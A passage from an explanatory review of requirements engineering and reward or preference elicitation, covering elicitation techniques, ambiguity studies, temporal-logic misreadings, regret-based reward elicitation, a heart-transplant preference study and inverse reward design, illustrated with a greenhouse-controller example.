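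| Inconsistent requirements | 44 (19%) | 15 |

Omission is again the most common complaint, but 39% of the respondents who picked incomplete requirements blamed them for a failure, compared with about half of those who picked changing goals or poor communication with the customer. Readers also can't tell from a survey whether a requirement that the customer adds in month ten was missing from the start or reflects a new wish.

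These are opinions about past projects, and the researchers could not check them because the answers were anonymous. The respondents most often blamed lack of time (42 organisations) and inexperienced requirements staff (41), and only 20 mentioned a customer who did not know what they wanted. They gave 91 causes for incomplete requirements, spread almost evenly over what the team was told, how it worked and who was on it. Poor elicitation techniques and missing completeness checks each made up only about 4% of these causes, so by the respondents' account, better elicitation techniques would remove a small part of the problem.

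Walia and Carver found similarly varied errors in the literature. They collected mistakes from 149 papers in software engineering and psychology and sorted them into 14 classes, which range from poor communication and ignorance of the domain to badly organised documents. The classes are meant for inspectors, the colleagues who check a requirements document for faults. Suppose that a function is missing because two sub-teams each assumed that the other would describe it. An inspector who recognises that error can check everything else that either team might have left to the other, instead of only adding the missing function.

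In classroom experiments by Walia, Carver and their colleagues, students inspected a document, learned the error classes and then inspected the document again, finding additional faults. They would probably have found some of these on a second reading even without the training, so the gain is evidence for the taxonomy only if a comparison group also reads the document twice.

### Interviews, card sorts, ladders and prototypes

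Analysts have dozens of techniques for drawing out requirements. In a card sort, the expert groups cards that name objects or situations, explains the grouping, then regroups them on a different basis. In laddering, the analyst starts from one statement and repeatedly asks "why?" to reach the goals behind it, or "how?" to reach the details. A prototype gives people something to try out and criticise.

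Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, reviewed the experiments that compared elicitation techniques. Interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective, while card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. Neither diagrams drawn during elicitation nor an analyst's experience had a clear benefit.

The finding about experience is surprising because Hickey and Davis, who interviewed expert analysts at length, write in *Elicitation Technique Selection* that experienced analysts do seem better at uncovering what users need. Novices often choose a technique because it is the only one they know or because it worked last time. The finding and Hickey and Davis's observation can both be true, since experienced analysts can't show skill in choosing a technique when an experimenter assigns it.

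Later reviews added studies but did not produce a firm ranking of elicitation techniques. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (2011) covers 30 studies of 43 techniques, with 100 results. The studies used 50 different measures of success, an average of two results per measure, and the reviewers could not pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis.

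Some of the best-known experiments used measures so different that their results can't be compared directly. In the late 1980s the psychologists Mike Burton and Nigel Shadbolt compared interviews, card sorts, laddering and thinking aloud by counting the clauses in the rules they could write from each session, and by timing the work, including transcription. A quick card sort can produce more clauses per hour than a slower method but fewer clauses in total. In 1984 Barry Boehm and colleagues tested prototyping by having seven student teams build the same small program, four from a written specification and three through prototypes, and measuring the effort and the finished software. The prototyping teams needed 45% less effort and wrote 40% less code, and their programs were easier to use but somewhat less robust and complete.

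None of these measures shows whether an expert has left out something important. If a researcher only counts rules, a technique that yields 40 trivial rules would score higher than one that yields the single rule on which a patient's life depends. The omission experiments in decision analysis came closer to measuring important omissions because they used master lists.

Students are also common in this research, as analysts, respondents or both. They are a reasonable choice for studying novice analysts but less suited to studying experts. A student who has just learned to classify rocks from a textbook can recite the rules, whereas a geologist with thirty years in the field may, like Slovic's radiologist, know only what the rock looks like.

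An experiment with students suggests that beginners could easily catch more ambiguities in requirements interviews if they and a second person reviewed the recordings. The study involved 42 students at universities in the United States and Australia. Of all the ambiguities the interviewers and second reviewers found, they noticed only 32% during the interviews and the other 68% in the review. The two people also noticed different ambiguities, so the second reviewer was useful. Interviews run by language models could be checked the same way, since they already produce a transcript.

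### Filling in a sentence template

In 2009 Alistair Mavin and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce proposed the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), a small set of sentence patterns for writing requirements. Most begin with a keyword that shows when the requirement applies: "when" for an event, "while" for a continuing state, "where" for an optional feature, and "if … then" for something unwanted, such as a broken sensor. A requirement that always applies has no keyword.

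Suppose that the grower's analyst first wrote:

"The system should warn the grower promptly about low temperatures, except during maintenance."

Rewritten with EARS, it could become:

"While the controller is not in maintenance mode, when the air temperature falls below 15 °C, the controller shall sound the alarm within 60 seconds."

The template has a place for the state, the trigger, the system and the response, so a missing part is easy to see. The analyst had to go back and ask the grower how cold is too cold and what sort of warning they want. But the sentence looks just as complete with a wrong number, and wrong limits were among the most dangerous faults in Lutz's data. Templates also don't help find requirements that nobody has thought of.

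The rewriting also introduced a new problem. If the house cools to 12 °C during maintenance and a technician then switches the controller back to normal, the new sentence, read literally, requires no alarm, because the temperature is already below 15 °C and so doesn't fall below it. The original was vague enough that a sensible programmer could have made the controller sound an alarm in this case.

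The Rolls-Royce team tested EARS by rewriting airworthiness regulations for aircraft engines and judged that the rewritten version had fewer of the usual defects. Because the team had invented the method and did the rewriting itself, this is good evidence that engineers can use the patterns but weaker evidence of how many faults the patterns prevent.

### Two ways to read "if"

Readers can interpret even a short sentence differently. One example is "If the air temperature is below 15 °C, the controller shall sound the alarm." Let C stand for "the house is cold" and A for "the alarm sounds". Some readers think cold is sufficient for the alarm, which gives the implication C → A. Others think it is also necessary, so that the alarm sounds only in the cold, which gives the equivalence C ↔ A.

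| House | Alarm | Allowed under C → A | Allowed under C ↔ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | sounds | yes | yes |
| cold | silent | no | no |
| warm | sounds | yes | no |
| warm | silent | yes | yes |

The readings differ only when the alarm sounds in a warm house. This causes trouble if the document also contains "If there is smoke, the controller shall sound the alarm." The two requirements are consistent under the first reading. Under the second, the alarm must both sound and stay silent when there is smoke in a warm house, so a program that checks for contradictions will report one.

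*How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) reports a survey in which 104 people who work with requirements interpreted 12 conditional clauses. They disagreed about whether the conditionals were implications or equivalences, even when they knew how the system behaved, so domain knowledge does not reliably settle the matter. A follow-up, *Automatic Creation of Acceptance Tests by Extracting Conditionals from Requirements* (2022), describes a program that turns such sentences into tests under either reading. For an implication, it generates only positive tests, such as cooling the sensor to 14 °C and checking that the alarm sounds. For an equivalence, it adds negative tests, such as warming the sensor to 16 °C and checking that the alarm stays silent. Someone still has to choose the reading, which for the grower means deciding whether the alarm may ever sound for another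 reason.

### How much harm ambiguity does

Textbooks treat ambiguity as one of the worst defects a requirement can have, and many practitioners agree. Ten experienced staff at MBDA Italy, a missile manufacturer, rated it among the most severe and most frequent defects in requirements. Studies that start from actual failures give a different impression.

De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, investigated a Dutch data-processing system that the customer cancelled in 2009 after independent testers found more than 100 blocking problems. The project had taken over 40,000 hours of work, against an estimate of 10,000, and the contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements were largely to blame.

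The requirements were ambiguous. Three experienced engineers who did not know the project each wrote down their interpretations of a sample of 102 requirements, then met to compare them. They agreed on only 36. They had two different interpretations of 41 requirements and three of the other 25. A separate review using a checklist of linguistic ambiguities classed 82 of the 102 as ambiguous.

De Bruijn and Dekkers then traced 40 of the 109 most serious problems to their causes. They blamed ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of the requirement, the testers had rejected the software because of another reading, and a clearer sentence would have prevented the dispute. They chose five of the 40 because these already looked like cases of ambiguity, and picked the other 35 at random.

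| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation, acknowledged by the contractor | 27 |
| No requirement covered the matter | 5 |
| Testers had not found a feature that existed | 3 |
| Problem could not be reproduced | 3 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |
| Ambiguous requirement | 1 |

The one ambiguous requirement was that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame". The contractor spent about 550 hours making them faster, a small part of a 30,000-hour overrun.

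The case is weaker evidence against clear writing than it appears. The contractor knew from the start that the document was unclear and held workshops with the customer to clarify it. Developers asked questions because they had noticed the ambiguity, and the project's records do not show how much of the overrun went into answering them. "Incorrect implementation" also describes the fault in the software but not its cause. Some of the 27 may have begun when a programmer misread a sentence, then conceded the point when a tester objected.

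A second team looked for the effect in 40 industrial projects and reported in 2013 that the ambiguity of a project's requirements did not correlate with the project's success or cause more defects in the test phase. With 40 projects, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant in a conventional test, so the study could have missed a modest effect but probably not a large one.

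The most plausible explanation is that ambiguity causes harm when nobody notices it. Tjong, Hartley and Berry, who drew up rules for avoiding ambiguous sentences, warn of subconscious disambiguation, in which a reader settles on one meaning without realising that there was another, and so has no reason to ask. A count of ambiguous sentences mixes these cases with harmless ones that everybody reads the same way and obvious ones that readers ask about.

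The kind of ambiguity matters too. In a more recent controlled experiment, 25 people from industry and universities drew models of what four requirements described. Ambiguous pronouns led people to connect the wrong things in their models, while passive sentences, which style guides for requirements discourage, made little difference.

Vagueness can even be useful, and *On the role of ambiguity in RE* (2010) argues against treating ambiguity only as a defect to avoid. The Dutch project had a requirement that users could control the whole application from the keyboard, and the customer deliberately left the contractor free to choose the keys. The testers objected because they had imagined different keys, but specifying every key in advance would have taken away that freedom.

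### Saying it in temporal logic

A formal language removes ambiguity by definition, since every formula has exactly one meaning. For systems that act over time, engineers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events. Divide the night into minutes, and let c mean that the house is cold, a that the alarm is sounding and r that the grower presses the reset button. LTL adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

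| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a | The alarm sounds in the next minute |
| F a | The alarm sounds now or in some later minute |
| G a | The alarm sounds now and in every later minute |
| a U r | The grower presses reset now or later, and the alarm sounds in every minute before that |

The analyst can now write

G(c → (a U r))

which means that whenever the house is cold, the alarm sounds until the grower presses reset.

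People who know these definitions still misread the formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) carried out the first study of such misconceptions, *Little Tricky Logic*. They asked learners to translate formulas into English and English into formulas. They also tested whether learners could tell which sequences of events satisfy a formula, because someone may understand the concept but struggle with the notation, or the reverse. In a later round, participants talked through their reasoning.

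One mistake they found is leaving out the G. Without it, the formula c → (a U r) applies only to the first minute. If the night begins at 17 °C, the formula is true whatever happens afterwards, even if the house freezes and no alarm sounds. The writer assumes that a rule holds all the time, as it would in English.

Many people also misread U, the "until" operator. In LTL, "a until r" holds only if r eventually happens, but they think it also holds if the alarm sounds forever and nobody presses reset. Under the analyst's formula, the controller therefore fails if the grower sleeps through the alarm. In Jackson's terms, the formula makes the machine responsible for something only a person can do. A weaker operator, usually written W, does not require r to happen, but an analyst has to know that they need it.

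Reading a specification as a whole is harder still. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to measured quantities and deadlines. For example, G(T < 15 → F₍₀,₁₎ a) can mean that the alarm sounds within a minute whenever the temperature is below 15 °C. Robotics researchers often recommend STL because, they say, people can check it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Participants saw the constraints on a player in a simple game of capture the flag and judged whether these would keep the player safe and let it complete its task.

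Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education both affected accuracy, but participants who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. Participants were about as confident when wrong as when right, so an engineer can't find the bad judgements by asking people how sure they are.

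In 2024 a team that included Siu tried to raise accuracy with active learning, in which people work through exercises instead of only reading an explanation. Accuracy reached 65%, but participants who did the exercises, with or without feedback, did not significantly outperform those who did none. The instruction was short, and better instruction may still help.

### Whether precision removes errors or hides them

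Suppose a grower asks for an alarm that rings if the greenhouse is cold. If an analyst translates "if" as →, the formula is precise, but it allows the alarm to ring all night when the greenhouse is warm. The grower may have meant that the alarm should ring only when the greenhouse is cold, and the formula doesn't show later readers that the original sentence was ambiguous.

Researchers in Germany had 17 graduate students turn a prose description of the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet, into a model written in one of several specification languages. Although the languages required precision, the students rarely noticed ambiguities in the description, and they misinterpreted them more often than other kinds of defect. They had to pick a meaning to continue the model, and they could do so without realizing that the text allowed another.

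By contrast, a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found 37 issues in the 1990s when it translated about 85 pages of requirements for the Saturn probe Cassini into formal logic. Most were undocumented assumptions, inconsistencies, or unusual cases that the text did not cover. The Cassini team was looking for problems and could raise them with spacecraft engineers, whereas the students had a model to finish. Translating requirements into logic probably helps only if the translator stops to ask what a sentence means.

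Tools can make it easier to notice a wrong decision. Schreiner, Brunhuemer and Fürst (2018), in *Teaching the Formalization of Mathematical Theories and Algorithms via the Automatic Checking*, describe students who waste most of their effort on proofs that cannot succeed, or that prove something of no interest, because the specification contains a mistake. Their system, RISCAL, tests a specification on small cases first. With five possible temperatures, an alarm that is on or off, and a night of four minutes, there are (5 × 2)⁴ = 10,000 possible nights, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. If even one night satisfies the formula but would be unacceptable to the grower, the formula is wrong. If no such night turns up, the formula might still allow an unacceptable night that is longer.

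NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) applies the idea to engineers who don't write logic. The user types a sentence in restricted English, such as "upon temperature < 15 the controller shall within 60 seconds satisfy alarm". FRET translates it into temporal logic and presents its meaning as a plain explanation, a diagram and a simulation in which the user can change the signals minute by minute. The grower's analyst might discover this way that a single beep within 60 seconds satisfies the requirement. The analyst might also discover that the alarm does not have to sound again if someone silences it and the house stays cold, because "upon" refers to the moment the house becomes cold.

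Researchers worked with an industrial partner to formalize requirements for an aircraft engine controller in FRET. The 14 prose requirements grew into 42 formal ones as the researchers filled in missing details, which they needed the partner's engineers to supply. The case study shows that FRET prompts useful questions, but no second team worked in ordinary prose for comparison, so it is unknown how many of those questions would have come up anyway.

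Other tools ask users to classify example behaviours instead of working with a formula. In 2020 Ivan Gavran, Eva Darulova and Rupak Majumdar presented a system that generates several candidate formulas from an English description and one example of the desired behaviour. It looks for behaviours that some candidates allow and others forbid, and the user accepts or rejects each one. If every answer eliminates half of the candidates, four answers are enough to choose among 16. The questions in *ClarifySTL* serve the same purpose. An LTL tutor published in 2025 by some of the *Little Tricky Logic* researchers uses a related method for teaching. Each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception, so the program can identify what a learner has misunderstood and choose the next exercise to address it.

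Judging one night is a much smaller task than judging a formula that covers every night, and a grower can do it without learning any logic. It is still an open question whether experts do it more accurately than Siu's participants checked their constraints. Answering it would require a direct comparison with the same people and the same system. The result also depends on the candidate formulas. If all 16 require the grower to press reset, the tool will never show a night on which they give different results for that requirement, and four careful answers will select a formula that still counts the night as a controller failure when the grower sleeps in.

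## Choosing the questions that could change the decision, from 2009

A program can ask the grower far fewer questions if it shows only the nights on which candidate formulas disagree. With reward functions it can ask even fewer, because two formulas can score a night differently and still make the same policy best. The program can skip any question whose answer wouldn't change how the controller behaves.

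Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, built a method on this idea, which they first presented in 2009. They gave three reasons why rewards are hard to specify. First, people have to turn a sense of good and bad into exact numbers, which they find extremely difficult. Second, people have to do this for every combination of state and action. Third, people are prone to reward-value confusion, as the grower was with the heater bonus. The method eases the first two difficulties by asking for fewer, rougher numbers. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that it does not address the third.

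### Regret when a reward is unknown

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor. Regan and Boutilier assume everything is known except the rewards, each of which has a lower and an upper bound. Let 𝓡 be the set of all reward functions within these bounds.

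Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times counted for less. The policy's expected return is then r·f, the sum of every reward multiplied by its f(s, a). If g stands for any rival policy, the definitions are:

- regret(f, r) = the maximum over g of (r·g − r·f)
- maximum regret(f) = the maximum over r in 𝓡 of regret(f, r)
- minimax regret = the minimum over f of maximum regret(f)

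Regret is what the controller loses by following f instead of the best policy for r. Maximum regret is the regret under the reward function that makes this loss largest. The controller follows the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which guarantees that no other policy would do better by more than that amount. The statistician Leonard Savage described the criterion in 1954 without endorsing it. Boutilier and other colleagues had applied it to single choices, such as configuring a product, in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*.

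Suppose the greenhouse controller can follow one of two policies on a cold night. The warm policy burns eight units of fuel and never lets the house get cold. The thrifty policy burns two units and leaves the house cold for three hours. Each unit of fuel subtracts one point, and r, the reward for each cold hour, is somewhere between −10 and 0. Without discounting, the warm policy returns −8 and the thrifty one −2 + 3r, so they tie at r = −2.

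| Policy | Regret if r = 0 | Regret if r = −10 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Thrifty | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The controller should therefore heat all night until it has more information. Regan and Boutilier also allow random choices. A controller that was thrifty on one night in five, chosen at random, could lower its maximum expected regret to 4.8.

### Is this reward at least b?

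A bound query asks whether a reward is at least some number b. Regan and Boutilier set b to the midpoint of the interval of possible values, so either answer halves the interval. The first question for the grower is whether r is at least −5. If the answer is no, the warm policy is best for every remaining value of r and the questions can stop, even though r could still be anything from −10 to −5.

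If the answer is yes, the next question is whether r is at least −2.5. A second yes leaves the range from −2.5 to 0. The warm policy could now lose 6 points and the thrifty one at most 1.5, so the controller switches. An older criterion, maximin, picks the policy whose worst possible return is highest. Under maximin, the controller would keep heating all night, because a worst return of −8 is better than one of −9.5. Regan and Boutilier preferred regret because maximin is cautious in this way.

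Few growers could say whether a cold hour is worth −5 points. An analyst can recast the question as a standard gamble, which only requires a choice. Suppose a mild hour is worth 0 and an hour of frost is worth −10. The analyst asks whether the grower would rather have one cold hour for certain or toss a coin between a mild hour and an hour of frost. The coin toss is worth −5 on average, so a grower who takes the cold hour has shown that r is at least −5. To test whether r is at least −2.5, the analyst lowers the chance of frost to one in four.

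An expert answering the gamble can still confuse reward with value. A grower judging an hour of frost may also consider the weak seedlings it leaves behind, and so judge more than the hour itself. Regan and Boutilier expected comparisons of whole policies or trajectories to separate reward from value, but they thought that policies would be hard to compare and that trajectories might contain irrelevant detail. They suggested showing summaries instead, such as the number of cold hours under each policy.

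### Which reward to ask about

Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for picking the next question. The simpler rule picks the reward with the widest interval, where Δ(s, a) is the upper bound minus the lower bound. The other rule, called "current solution", picks the reward with the largest value of

max{f(s, a), g(s, a)} × Δ(s, a)

Here f is the policy with the smallest maximum regret so far, and g is the best policy under the adversary's reward function. If neither policy ever visits a state, learning that state's reward will not reduce the regret.

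For example, the reward for an hour above 40 °C might also be unknown and lie between −50 and 0. The widest-interval rule would rank the question about this reward first. But neither the warm nor the thrifty policy overheats the house, so the current-solution rule gives the question a score of 0 × 50 = 0. The question about a cold hour scores 3 × 10 = 30, because the thrifty policy leads to three cold hours.

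The first test used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 rewards. With the current-solution rule, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The method had usually found a near-optimal policy before the 50th question and needed the rest to prove it. At the end, 67.8% of the initial uncertainty remained, measured as the total length of the intervals. The widest-interval rule cut this to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

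The second test was a problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states, 10 actions and 900 rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the rewards. Questions guided by maximin covered 68%. Some of the saving came from Regan and Boutilier's assumption that extra resources never make a server worse off.

Both tests used simulated respondents who answered from the true rewards without error. The tests show how little a program may need to ask, but not whether its questions correct human mistakes. In the greenhouse, the method could not detect a mistake, because each question falls inside the interval left by the earlier answers, so no answer can contradict another. If r is −3 but the grower says it is at least −2.5, the controller adopts a thrifty policy for which the guaranteed maximum loss is 1.5 points, but the actual loss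 is 3.

Computing regret was also slow. Regan and Boutilier could compute it exactly only for small problems, and the approximation they used for the servers can understate it, so a result of zero does not quite prove that a policy is optimal. One shortcut is to list every policy that could be optimal, but they reported in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that this usually fails because the list is too long. They instead pruned and extended the list during the questioning. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) offers a faster way to build such a list. Weng and Zanuttini changed the questions. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, they assumed that people can only put rewards in order, and had a tutor compare sequences of rewards while the program searched for the best policy.

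### Forty questions about heart transplants

A regret-based method stops once it has enough information for the current choice, but the remaining uncertainty may matter if the options change. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tried to learn each person's weights in full so that they would remain useful as donor supply, medical practice and the rules change.

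The body that runs organ allocation in the United States has asked people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, matters more if all else is equal. Like "How important is fuel?", this question includes no amounts. Zilberstein and colleagues object that it is about the means of allocation, when people really care about the results. Their own questions showed two possible results for the whole system, each described by six objectives. In one example, option B gained 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and avoided 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but gave 55 fewer transplants a year to patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

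The model is a weighted sum, with each objective scaled from 0 to 1. In the first phase, the program asks up to 30 questions, each comparing two results that score equally under its current estimate. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, as in Shi and Knox's procedure. The second phase starts from a grid of millions of candidates and uses further answers to discard those that cannot be right.

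Zilberstein and colleagues prove that any such method needs a minimum number of questions. Each answer has three possible values, so Q answers can distinguish at most 3^Q cases. With d objectives and a precision of ε, the number of weightings to tell apart grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d−1). Q must therefore grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). For six objectives and a precision of 0.05, this suggests a minimum of about 5 × log₃ 20 ≈ 14 questions, ignoring a constant that the proof doesn't specify. For their own method, they guarantee only that the expected number of questions grows no faster than roughly d² log²(1/ε).

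Without the weighted sum, if we know only that more of each objective is never worse, finding the best result for just two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, d. The proof uses preferences that depend on which half of the objectives do well. Six objectives have only 20 such halves, so the result is a weaker argument against unrestricted preferences for this list than for longer ones.

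These guarantees assume answers without error. To allow for mistakes, the program can keep any weights that contradict an answer by no more than a margin δ, which was 0.01 in the study with real people. In simulations with random errors of up to 0.1 in each comparison, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35, against a target of 0.05. This was 30% better than a rival method that needs about as few questions. Choosing evenly matched pairs makes each answer informative, but people answer less reliably when two results are nearly equal.

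Twenty-six people finished the study, after an average of 39.8 questions (between 17 and 74). Another 22 gave up, after 8.3 questions on average. Clinical experts had helped to choose the six objectives, but the participants came from academic communities. More than half had doctorates, and the published demographics do not cover medical experience. Their weights varied widely:

| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
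|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance that the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each participant then answered ten more questions about randomly chosen pairs. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% when "too close to call" responses are excluded. The rate rises to 91.2% if wrong predictions count as correct when the predicted difference is at most 0.1, but this also counts some real errors as correct. The study does not report how often people would repeat their own answers, so the wrong predictions could come from participants answering inconsistently or from a formula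 that does not fit their preferences.

Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. Language models that read these explanations predicted at most 79.2% of this group's answers, while the weighted sum predicted 82.3%, a difference of four answers out of 130. This result doesn't suggest that the weighted sum missed anything important, but better use of the explanations might still show that it did.

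Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to match them. In a simulation based on records from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US rules. But a policy that ignored the weights and gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92%. By Regan and Boutilier's standard, many of the 40 questions probably had little effect on this decision. They could matter more if future policies force a sharper choice between years of life and fairness.

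### Cutting a polyhedron

Marketing researchers had been choosing questions in a similar way since the early 2000s. In the polyhedral method of Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Duncan Simester, the weights a customer might give a product's features form a polyhedron, and each choice the customer makes between two products cuts away roughly half of it. The method works well in practice, but successive cuts can be nearly parallel, so nobody could guarantee that the polyhedron would shrink to a point.

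Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, supplied a guarantee by deciding on the cuts first. With N attributes, the weights have N − 1 free dimensions because they add up to 1. The program finds the smallest ball that contains the solid and plans N − 1 cuts through its centre, all at right angles to one another. It then works out a pair of products that produces each cut. Every round multiplies the radius of the ball by at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)). If the first ball has radius ρ, the program needs no more than

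(N − 1) × ⌈2 log(2ρ/ε) / log((N − 1)/(N − 2))⌉

questions to reach a precision of ε, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For six attributes whose weights cannot be negative, and a precision of 0.05, this comes to 165. It is a worst case, but it is far more than the 40 or so questions that the heart study needed for a similar target.

The guarantee also depends on the explicit assumption that neither the respondent nor the person recording the answers makes a mistake. A single wrong answer can permanently remove the true weights from the solid, and the program will then converge on the wrong point. Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated decision maker, which can easily compare a product with attributes (0, 0.7, 0.08) to one with (0.7, 0, 0). Only the difference between the products affects the cut, so comparing (5, 3, 4) with (4, 4, 4) is mathematically the same as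 comparing (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) with (6.3, 5.8, 6.1). Wei and colleagues note that the round numbers are easier to compare, while the others may be more realistic. If people construct preferences as they answer, they may answer the two questions differently.

### When the list is incomplete

These guarantees cover only the rewards or weights on the list. If the greenhouse model leaves out humidity, maximum regret can fall to zero for a policy that lets mould destroy the crop. Pairwise answers can also hide the omission. A grower who knows that cheap nights tend to be damp may choose the more expensive night, and the program will then lower the weight on fuel. In the heart study, participants who cared about a seventh objective could mention it only in an optional comment, which the elicitation algorithm did not use.

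*Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, by Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, lets people add some considerations of their own. A car buyer may care about safety, which the catalogue doesn't list and which a parent and a fast driver define differently. The program asks whether particular cars count as safe and learns the buyer's definition from the answers. *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, by the same researchers in 2010, extends the method by adding a bonus to a car's utility if the car meets the buyer's definition. The program learns the size of the bonus along with the definition. Mixing questions about the definition with questions about utility can save effort. If safety turns out to require side airbags and no car in the buyer's price range has them, the program can skip the rest of the definition. But the buyer has to think of safety, and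 the definition can use only attributes in the catalogue. A grower could define "healthy air" this way only if the system already recorded humidity.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a robot that can learn a missing feature from a person before it updates its reward function. The robot is therefore not limited to a fixed catalogue of features, though someone still has to recognise that one is missing.

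A person may also neglect a listed feature when demonstrating a task to a robot. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) presents a method for detecting such features and requesting more demonstrations of them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, object that this asks people to repeat something they have already struggled to do. Their robot asks for pairwise comparisons instead. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and chooses pairs that differ in the neglected features. It also tells the person which features to focus on.

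In simulations, resetting the estimates improved results by up to 30.8% over standard question selection when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the reset and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. The robot still needs a list of candidate features. A language model helps it ignore irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple when the robot is carrying coffee, but the method doesn't add features missing from the list.

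## Treating a written reward function as evidence, from 2017

Suppose the grower buys a cart to carry seedlings across the yard and writes a reward function for it. The cart loses one point for every metre it travels, and two more for every metre on grass. The yard has only paths and grass, so the function doesn't mention seedbeds. A year later the grower moves the cart to a second yard, where the shortest route crosses a freshly sown bed. If the cart maximises the written function, it will drive over the seeds.

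In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a system treat the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The function is probably a good choice for the situations the designer had in mind, but it may not be informative about any others. They compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

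### From the draft back to the goal

Inverse reward design starts from a model of the designer. Let M be the environment that the designer had in mind, and let w be one candidate for the true weights. For any draft, φ(draft) lists the totals that count along the route the draft produces in M, such as metres driven and metres on grass. The true return of that route is then w·φ(draft), and the probability that the designer writes this draft is

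P(draft | w, M) = exp(β w·φ(draft)) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good the designer is at the job. If β is 0, the designer picks drafts at random, and if it is large, the designer nearly always picks one that works well in M. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every draft the designer could have written. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | draft, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(draft)) / Z(w)

In the grower's first yard, the cart could cross four metres of grass or drive six metres along the path. Suppose the true reward function deducts either 0 or 2 extra points per metre of grass and either 0 or 3 per metre of seedbed, so there are four candidate functions. All four are equally likely at first, the grower could have written any of them, and β is 1. The grower's draft sends the cart along the path.

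If grass really carries an extra penalty of 2, the path returns −6 and the grass −12. Two of the four possible drafts lead to each route, so the probability of this draft is e⁻⁶ / (2e⁻⁶ + 2e⁻¹²), or about 0.50. If grass carries no extra penalty, crossing it returns −4, and the probability of the draft is e⁻⁶ / (2e⁻⁶ + 2e⁻⁴), or about 0.06. The chance that the grower cares about grass therefore rises from 50% to 89%. The chance that the grower cares about seedbeds stays at 50%, because neither route touches one and the draft's zero for seedbeds is therefore no evidence either way.

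In the second yard, the direct route is five metres long and crosses two metres of seedbed, while the path takes nine metres.

| Route | Return if seedbeds cost nothing extra | Return if they cost 3 per metre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the seedbed | −5 | −11 | −8 |
| Along the path | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A cart that maximises the average reward still drives over the seeds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average ignores the uncertainty calculated during inference. They had the system plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions instead, which sends the cart along the path. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, a grid with one tile whose reward the learner doesn't know. With average rewards, crossing the tile scores 8.0 and going around it scores 5.2. Once the planner subtracts two standard deviations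 for uncertainty, crossing drops to 2.7 and going around scores higher.

This kind of caution can make a system miss opportunities. If the unfamiliar surface in the second yard were a newly paved shortcut, the cart would avoid that too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a robot that steers clear of a giant pot of gold, and they expected systems would need to go back to the designer with questions.

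### Lava that nobody mentioned

The tests used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The maps used to design the reward function contained dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps also had lava on about 5% of their squares. A robot that followed the written reward function literally often drove into the lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning mostly avoided it.

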